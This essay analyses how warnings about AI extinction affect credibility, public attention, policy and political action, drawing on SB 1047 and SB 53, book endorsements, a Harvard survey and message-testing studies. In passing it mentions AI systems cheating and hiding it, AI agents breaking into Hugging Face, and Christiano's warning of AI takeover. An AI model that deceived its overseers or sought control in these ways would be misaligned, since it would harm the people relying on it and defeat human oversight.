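Soares admits that the veto didn't distinguish between their views. To see why, suppose (the numbers are invented) that a bill like SB 1047 has a 50% chance of becoming law if politicians mainly punish strange claims, and a 40% chance if they mainly punish evasiveness. A veto is then 50% likely under the first theory and 60% likely under the second, so it favours the second by only 1.2 to 1, which is weak evidence.

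A bill that openly warned of extinction would be a better test. Suppose it had a 5% chance of passing under the first theory and a 30% chance under the second. If it passed, that would favour the second theory by 6 to 1. If it failed, which is likely under both, that would favour the first by only about 1.4 to 1, so a single defeat would be weak evidence.

A year after the veto, and after Soares had published his essay, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It requires less of companies than the vetoed bill did. Large developers have to report incidents, publish their safety plans and protect whistleblowers, but they don't need outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

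The drafter could reasonably cite SB 53 as a milder bill that passed, but mildness wasn't the only difference. Newsom had commissioned an expert report on AI policy after the veto, and the new bill drew on it. Politicians had also watched AI improve for another year. Soares could say that a law about publishing plans and filing reports is just what he was complaining about. Yet SB 53 also covers loss of control, so a bill can have modest requirements and still mention a danger that many people associate with science fiction.

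Neither the veto nor the signature shows what would have happened to a bill about extinction, because nobody introduced one. They also can't show which approach makes people safer. A weak law might lead to stronger ones, or it might let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

### Praise for a blunt book

Soares's best evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Yudkowsky published in September 2025. As the title suggests, they softened the message very little. Before publication they asked prominent people for endorsements. MIRI reports that they approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one didn't have time. They also did well with people they reached through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the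 actor Stephen Fry.

Soares reports that most of the famous people he and Yudkowsky emailed without an introduction didn't reply. Most of the people they approached who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. They tried to keep a table of all their attempts, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can work out an overall success rate.

Five out of seven is impressive, but the sample is tiny. Even if the seven had been randomly selected from the profession, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 96%. They weren't, since Soares and Yudkowsky presumably chose people they thought might say yes. Someone may also endorse a book because they think it deserves readers, without agreeing that everyone will die.

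The endorsements do count against the strictest version of rationing. If saying "everyone dies" used up a speaker's credibility at once, five senior professionals would not have put their names next to it. The SB 1047 drafter, advising Soares on which names would impress people in Washington, said the endorsements were slightly breaking their picture of the Overton window. But the drafter cautioned that courage working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

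The critic who had asked about SB 1047 went further and attributed the change in Washington almost entirely to better AI. Soares answered that congressional staff had already been receptive when he started meeting them in the summer of 2023. He thought stories of AI systems cheating and hiding it had contributed at least as much to the change as gains in ability, and that the people who kept bringing those stories to Congress deserved some credit.

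Members of Congress behaved more as Wildeford would have predicted. Some praised the book in private, but none of them was willing to endorse it publicly when Soares wrote his essay. Evidently they still thought that endorsing the claim would hurt them, whether or not they believed it.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares spoke about the book at Harvard University. He and Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who hosted the event, surveyed the audience before and after. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions at the end.

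Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The shift was smaller than it sounds. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Although the newcomers moved most, 61% of all people chose the same range both times.

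| How much people had heard about AI risk before | Number of people | Estimate rose | No change | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to weigh Kestin's objections, such as that language models learn human values from human writing. Only two people changed their answers, so the pattern could just as easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, it would suit MIRI's strategy fairly well, since MIRI mostly tries to reach policymakers and the public, but it would reflect less well on the argument.

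The audience was not typical. They had come to an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys, 70% of American voters (2023) and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates (2024) agreed with the same statement. About 180 people attended the talk, and 40 of them answered the first survey but not the second. If those 40 left unimpressed, the matched results make the talk look better than it was.

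There was also no control group. People had just spent an hour with a speaker whose opinion they knew, and some may have given the answer he would have liked, even anonymously. Nobody asked them again a month later. Nobody asked whether they trusted Soares more or less afterwards, which is the question that matters most for weirdness points.

The study's main limitation is that no similar audience heard a milder talk. An hour on AI-assisted cyberattacks might have raised the estimates as much or more, and we could find out only by comparing the messages directly in an experiment. The study does show that a blunt talk doesn't necessarily alienate a sympathetic audience. Because Kestin spent much of the hour raising objections, the study is evidence for speaking plainly while inviting argument, as Soares's critic had recommended.

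### Christiano's warning

Christiano spent years warning about AI in measured language. On 9 November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, published the lecture in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth. He said anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

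He said that the chance of an AI takeover couldn't be calculated with a quantitative model, and that any figure was someone's subjective opinion. He felt that the chance would be roughly even if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower because he didn't expect them to go that fast, but he still thought the risk was exceptionally high with realistic policies.

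Hollander's theory fits this case well. Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. This record gives him a great deal of credit, and the title of Wiblin's post draws on it. Listeners also learn more from a warning when the speaker doesn't always give one. Yudkowsky may have been right all along, but listeners would learn little about what had changed in 2026 from another alarming statement by him that year.

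Wiblin's only complaint about Christiano was that he had published so little in recent years. That is the drawback of saving credibility for later, because people who would have listened to Christiano in 2024 had to wait.

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) covered the second lecture and reported the takeover claim without mockery, though it led with the board member's views on the pace of AI development. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) repeated a more sceptical comment from Gizmodo that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, but Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to leave it at that.

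Infobae also noted that in September Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Many people would be surprised that "high risk" meant something like 15%, although most would refuse to board a plane with that chance of crashing. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer kills roughly a quarter of Canadians, so his claim implies that he expects a lot of risk after the first three years or has become more worried since September.

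A warning like this can damage a speaker's credibility even if it is correct. If the true chance of a takeover within three years is 15%, there is an 85% chance that none will have happened by November 2029. If none has, some people will remember Christiano as having predicted one. Repeating the 15% figure alongside the words "high risk" would give him a better defence, though it would make the headline less striking.

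## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Warnings about extinction could lead people to stop worrying about the harm AI already does, even if the warnings don't damage the speaker's credibility. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. The present harms include biased decisions about loans and policing, deepfake pornography, misinformation and lost jobs. Some campaigners fear the opposite, that everyday issues will draw attention away from existential risk.

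### The complaint in 2023

The argument intensified after an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in AI development. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which warned about the harms of large language models, replied within days in a statement from DAIR (2023), a research institute. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought its language about "powerful digital minds" steered people towards imaginary risks. They also complained that it addressed none of the ongoing harms, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

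Gebru, Bender and their colleagues complained in part that someone who reads that an AI might go rogue may blame the machine instead of the companies that build it. They wanted to hold those companies accountable, and asked for laws that would make them disclose their training data and model designs. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

In June, *Nature*'s editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared the extinction warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

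Price (2024), a philosopher, replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and he thought a risk to the whole species should certainly be no higher than that. The editors would therefore need to be extremely confident before dismissing the danger, and he doubted they had the expertise. This is a good reason to take extinction seriously, but it doesn't answer the complaint about distraction, because a danger that deserves attention can still draw it away from other problems.

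Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the complaint into separate causal claims: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, and shifts companies' public statements and legislation towards future risks. They found little evidence for any of these. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the extinction warnings. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so this isn't a neutral review. The lack of evidence is also only weak reassurance, because hardly anyone had tried to measure these effects.

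### Four kinds of attention

"Attention" can mean what individuals worry about, what the press covers, what legislators spend their time on, or what funders pay for. Someone can become more afraid of one thing without becoming less afraid of another, but a committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money. Evidence about one kind of attention may therefore be a poor guide to the others, and the best evidence so far is about individuals.

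### Three experiments on individual concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

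Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about existential threats from AI. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated various risks. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it, which they call "capability". They realised that people might be mixing up how likely a problem was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

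The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. By convention, a result counts as significant if its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With that many tests, some results will look significant by luck, so they also calculated stricter, adjusted P values.

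| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
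| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Ratings of immediate harms mostly stayed about the same or rose slightly. People thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of which headlines they had seen. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising because existential harms threaten humanity's survival.

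The one result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment. Study 3 was larger and didn't replicate it. Study 3's unadjusted P value of 0.45 suggests that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. So the headlines may have made immediate harms seem very slightly less important, but a large effect looks unlikely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which seems about right.

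Reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following months of podcasts and news. People can also rate everything nine out of ten, but a voter writing to a senator has to choose what to write about. The last study took place in June 2024, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and heads of government called for controls, so people might react differently now.

The participants were also members of the public, and the critics were at least as worried about powerful institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented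 harms less visible.

### What the press covers

In a study of news from 27 countries, articles about AI's negative effects mentioned existential risks much less often than societal or legal ones. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles reporting a negative effect of AI and to categorize those effects. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of the articles. Legal and rights issues, such as privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.2%. An article could count in several categories, so some of that 7.2% also covered present harms.

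These figures are rough. The model's classifications matched those of human readers only moderately well, though the match was good enough on existential risk for the researchers to keep that category. They could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, because many were behind paywalls or had disappeared.

A second analysis, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered 12,385 articles from six countries and used different categories. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 37% of the American articles and deliberate misuse in 31%. Failures of AI safety appeared in 20%, but that category includes both chatbots with weak guardrails and AI causing human extinction. Right-leaning American outlets wrote more about extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote more about weak guardrails.

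*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) also found that three leading US daily newspapers emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

Extinction clearly hasn't taken over the news, but even a small share of coverage could have displaced reporting on present harms. A critic might point out that only 1.9% of the articles in the 27-country sample covered environmental harm, about a quarter as many as covered existential risk, even though "Stochastic Parrots" had warned about AI's energy use in 2021. The data don't show that coverage of one affected coverage of the other. A better test would follow the same newspapers before and after a burst of extinction coverage, such as the one in May 2023. Even that would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT was increasing coverage of nearly every AI topic at the same time.

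### What legislators spend time on

The clearest evidence that talk of extinction distracts governments is probably the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international forums and national governments were better placed to handle problems such as bias. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do handle them.

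President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered present harms such as bias, fraud, privacy violations and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that existential fears would divert legislators' attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk.

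According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and mustn't distract policymakers from nearer problems, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

Arvind Narayanan once believed the distraction argument, but when Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the experiments dealt only with individual opinions, but he no longer believed that distraction was happening in policy either. He said that since Biden's order, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

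The critics may have been right that industry has too much influence, even if talk of extinction isn't the reason. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so senators did spend time on present harms. But the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and Leach argues that their stories about AI made other approaches to governing it seem infeasible or even anti-American. She worries that faith in technological progress keeps legislators from examining harms fairly.

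Optimism may well be the bigger distraction in US states too. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policy discussions, found that 83% of states discussed how AI could improve government services, while 58% discussed how it could harm them. States also covered the risks in much less depth than the benefits. Neither study measured what would have happened without the extinction warnings, but both suggest that topics other than extinction also compete with present harms for attention.

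### Who gets the money

There is less evidence on funding, and it is older. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, the foundation gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about four times as much per year. It also increased its yearly support for DAIR. That November, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

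These grants make a sudden collapse in funding implausible. But foundations take months to approve a grant, so 2023 was too early to see much effect, and the grants might have grown even faster without the extinction warnings. Money for work on existential risk displaces other work only if the donor would otherwise have funded that other work. Someone who gives to AI alignment because they fear extinction might never have paid for a study of biased hiring software.

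### When two worries help each other and when they compete

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI already does to society may worsen other existential risks. For example, people who can no longer tell real videos from fake ones would find it harder to agree on what to do in a pandemic. Someone who cares only about extinction would then still have a reason to care about deepfakes.

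Some rules also help with both worries, without sacrificing one for the other. The pause letter and its critics both called for watermarks on synthetic media. Watermarks could protect people from fraud and fake pornography now, and could make it harder for an AI that had escaped control to impersonate people. They would probably help more against fraud and fake pornography, since a very capable AI might learn to remove them.

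Work on present harms and work on extinction compete for money when a budget is fixed. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and receives two proposals that each cost $10 million. One team wants to check the software that governments use to detect benefit fraud, which has wrongly accused families in the past. The other wants to find out whether advanced AI systems are hiding their aims. The foundation can fund only one. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction argument, accept that there may be trade-offs like this. For instance, removing biased and toxic text from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

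What the foundation should do depends mostly on how big the risks are. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion will think the second proposal is a waste of money and that talking about it is a distraction, while someone who puts it at 15% may think the benefits software can wait. Evidence that newspaper readers can worry about present harms and extinction at the same time wouldn't change either person's mind.

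## Which messages move people to act

Many people who think AI is likely to end humanity don't treat it as a political priority. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI that highly.

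That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two. Roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else, and rounding may account for the difference. A campaign that convinced more people that extinction is likely might therefore do little to make AI a voting issue.

### How much does AI matter to voters?

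In October 2026, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote in the midterm elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked eleventh out of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84%. The average voter called about eight of the issues very important.

Pollsters can get even higher numbers by asking whether people agree with a statement. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. This is compatible with only 27% thinking extinction likely, because a risk can be serious without being likely. But agreeing takes no effort, and the statement about Congress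 combines two claims, so the result is a poor guide to what anyone would do.

Data centres seem to be the part of AI that voters act on. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in the November exit polls, more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, and large majorities didn't want one in their community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns. But when CBS News (2026) asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

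Data centres are a far more ordinary concern than human extinction, but they matter to voters partly because people can see the building and ask a candidate to block it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the poll for The Argument, worried that it would take a crisis to make the larger dangers matter to voters in the same way. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, compared AI to abortion. Polls didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had overturned it. Warnings are most useful before a disaster, but today's low ranking may be a poor guide to how voters would react after one.

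### The Seismic study

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should raise AI's salience by talking about everyday harms instead of extinction. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

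Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

This technique, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message top marks. A simple way to score a message is to count how often people pick it as best and subtract how often they pick it as worst. If a message is picked as best in 40 of the 100 questions where it appears and as worst in 15, it scores +25. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey, so chance probably had little influence on the ranking.

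Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest people. Messages about existential risk came last. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

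The ranking is good evidence that Americans in late 2025 found these messages about jobs more compelling than these messages about extinction. It can't measure how much more action the messages about jobs would produce. Respondents choose one best and one worst message in every question, so some theme has to come last even if all of them move people to act. The table gives invented chances that two people would sign a petition after reading each message.

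| Message about | An easily persuaded voter | A reluctant voter |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 60% | 4% |
| Children | 55% | 3% |
| Weapons | 50% | 2% |
| Extinction | 45% | 1% |

Both voters would pick the jobs message as best and the extinction message as worst, so the survey would record identical answers. Yet switching from the extinction message to the jobs message would raise the first voter's chance of signing by only a third, but quadruple the second voter's.

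People may also be wrong about what would move them to act. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme, which did best in the survey, could therefore lead people to retrain instead of contacting their representative.

Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could noticeably lower its score. Mental health would have scored about zero without its message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Better-written messages might likewise have raised the score for existential risk, but it did poorly in so many groups that a complete reversal is unlikely.

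The study comes from advocates. Two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, another works for the campaign agency Blue State, and another for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They worry about extinction themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to do worse. But they had already concluded that everyday harms were the better subject for messages, and they present the survey as validating that conclusion.

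### Do reminders of death put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues also offer psychological explanations for the result. According to terror management theory, people who think about their own death become defensive and cling to what they already believe. A slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might therefore catch people's attention but lead them to dismiss it. They add that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid AI progress sound unrealistic, and that people engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI.

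The claim about death has the weakest support. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested 1,550 participants across 17 laboratories to try to reproduce a classic 1994 finding that reminders of death make people defend their worldview more strongly. They couldn't reproduce it under any conditions, and concluded that it was either a false positive or depended on conditions that nobody fully understands or that no longer exist. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports another failure, in a test of whether thinking about death made people more patriotic, with 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and 784 Americans online.

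Part of the theory has held up better. Rife (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, describes how 22 laboratories, with 3,447 participants, found that a reminder of death brings more death-related thoughts to mind. But people can have such thoughts without rejecting the message that caused them.

Terror management also fits the Seismic results poorly. When the focus groups discussed children, they repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots, so death evidently didn't make that subject unappealing. Weapons of mass destruction scored better than existential risk, though they also threaten people's lives.

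Personal relevance is a more plausible explanation. Parents can easily imagine losing a child, but few people have experienced anything like an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues use the same idea to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion. Many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about extinction should work better once people have seen AI do something dangerous on its own. Their survey took place nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't show whether that has started to happen.

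### Fear and something to do about it

Health researchers have spent decades studying fear appeals, messages that try to frighten people into following advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, the more frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. Someone who saw it would be more persuaded than someone in the comparison group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

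A meta-analysis of 248 studies found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Messages in 89 of the studies mentioned death, and terror management theory's predictions about such messages failed.

Fear appeals worked about twice as well when they also told people that they could do something and that it would help, with an average effect of 0.43 instead of 0.21. The average effect was also 0.43 for advice that people could follow once, such as getting a vaccine, and 0.21 for advice they had to keep following, such as exercising. This suggests that it would be easier to get a frightened voter to sign a petition than to attend meetings every month.

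Making a frightening message even more frightening may not help. In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones. Messages that stressed only how bad the outcome would be had no clear effect on behaviour, but messages that also stressed the listener's own risk did affect it.

A warning that everyone will die tells listeners that they face the worst possible outcome, but it usually offers no convincing remedy. A smoker who quits reduces their own risk of cancer, whereas one voter who calls Congress can't stop an AI company and has to hope that many others call too. Campaigners who want people to act on fear of extinction probably gain more by explaining how calls have changed a bill than by describing the catastrophe in more detail.

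This is an extrapolation, because most of the research is about personal health. The figures for different kinds of message also come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Researchers still disagree about the basic result. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites critics who think fear appeals work only in very rare cases.

Behaviour is also harder to change than opinions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies measured what people did. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal, and just as many people got vaccinated either way.

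Talking about children doesn't guarantee action either. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a climate experiment with American parents, letters written in the voice of a future child stirred the parents' emotions but didn't make them more willing to act. A letter from an unrelated person in the future had about the same effect. The result may not carry over from climate change to AI, but it is a reason to be careful with the Seismic study's second-best theme.

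### From opinions to signatures

Most research on AI messages measures only what people believe, including Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments and the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) also offered people a real petition. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, and others read nothing.

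Everyone then said whether they wanted politicians to intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. Among people who had read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The table shows how the statements changed those figures, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: AI will create jobs and raise productivity | −2.6 | −3.0 |
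| Balanced: the future is uncertain | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic: AI will cut jobs and worsen working conditions | +6.7 | No significant change |

Jobs were the most effective theme in the Seismic study, and the pessimistic statement is the closest to what a campaigner would use. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want government action but no more willing to sign anything, which suggests that a warning about jobs can shift opinion without moving people to act. According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential", but the optimistic and balanced statements caused that reduction, so it shouldn't worry a campaigner who only wants to raise alarm.

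Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition and about 3% did, so at most one in 14 of those who said they would sign went through with it. Part of this gap may be due to the survey's design, because the polling company allowed a link to the petition only at the very end. Even so, the gap is a good reason to be sceptical of any message test that relies on what people expect to do, including the Seismic study.

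Battiston and colleagues couldn't match the signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so they know how each statement affected promises but not how it affected signatures. They also didn't test a warning about extinction. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they could no longer detect any effect of the statements on policy preferences, so the effect of a single message may fade whatever its subject.

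### Reports from canvassers

People who talk to voters in person have given more hopeful accounts. One volunteer campaigned in spring 2026 for Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic congressional primary in New York whom many AI safety advocates supported. The volunteer reported that about 90% of the voters had a full conversation about AI, and that four to eight an hour seemed persuaded. In about 160 hours of persuasive canvassing since 2020, the volunteer had never seen an issue get such a response.

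The volunteer took this to mean that voters were surprisingly open to talking about existential risk. Others doubted this interpretation. When voters agree that "we could lose control" of AI, they may be thinking of employers and large companies they can't control rather than machines taking over. The same ambiguity may have inflated the 84% in the AI Policy Institute poll.

The volunteer said the conversations were about losing control and companies moving too fast, and didn't involve estimating the odds of extinction. The volunteer thought that telling people everyone would die soon would only discourage them, and knew of no one else in the group who used explicit language about existential risk.

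These reports concern real conversations, but they are weak evidence. The volunteer who judged which conversations had succeeded was an advocate, and the voters had already stopped to read a flyer. Campaigns could get much better evidence at little expense by randomly assigning scripts to volunteers and counting how many people donate, volunteer or call their representative.

### Should campaigners start with everyday grievances?

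Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to laws that also protect against catastrophe. For example, public anger over chatbots and teenage suicide might lead to mandatory safety testing, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. They concede that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

Other campaigners disagree about whether to take that chance. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which favours a broad coalition, quotes people on both sides. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that organised voters will shape what it does. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. McCoy thinks that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw far more. He sees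 these issues as symptoms of a few executives and investors holding enormous power and answering to nobody, which is a problem that people who fear extinction also want to solve.

John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mostly about extinction but wants to "take side roads to get to the destination". He thinks people need more persuading that they can make a difference than that superintelligence is bad. Research on fear appeals supports this view.

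Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He fears that a campaign that takes up everyone's concerns will eventually drop existential risk. Child safety laws and bans on data centres can attract supporters without being good policy. He also thinks the field's greatest strengths are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

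The Seismic study is evidence only about how many people act, but much of the dispute is about what they ask for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 out of every 1,000 people who hear a message about jobs contact their representative, compared with 10 out of every 1,000 who hear one about extinction. If a fifth of the 30 ask for something that would also help to keep AI under control, such as outside audits, the jobs message produces six useful requests. If nine-tenths of the 10 do, the extinction message produces nine. Leicht would then be right to worry, even though three times as many people acted on the jobs message. But if half of the 30 asked for audits, the jobs message would produce 15 useful requests, and McCoy would be right.

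Two polls suggest that everyday grievances can lead to broader demands, though advocates ran both. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 57% of voters preferred banning data centres in their area to allowing them with no rules on AI. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety standards, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centre. The standards included both protection against extreme risks and retraining for workers, so it isn't clear which part persuaded people.

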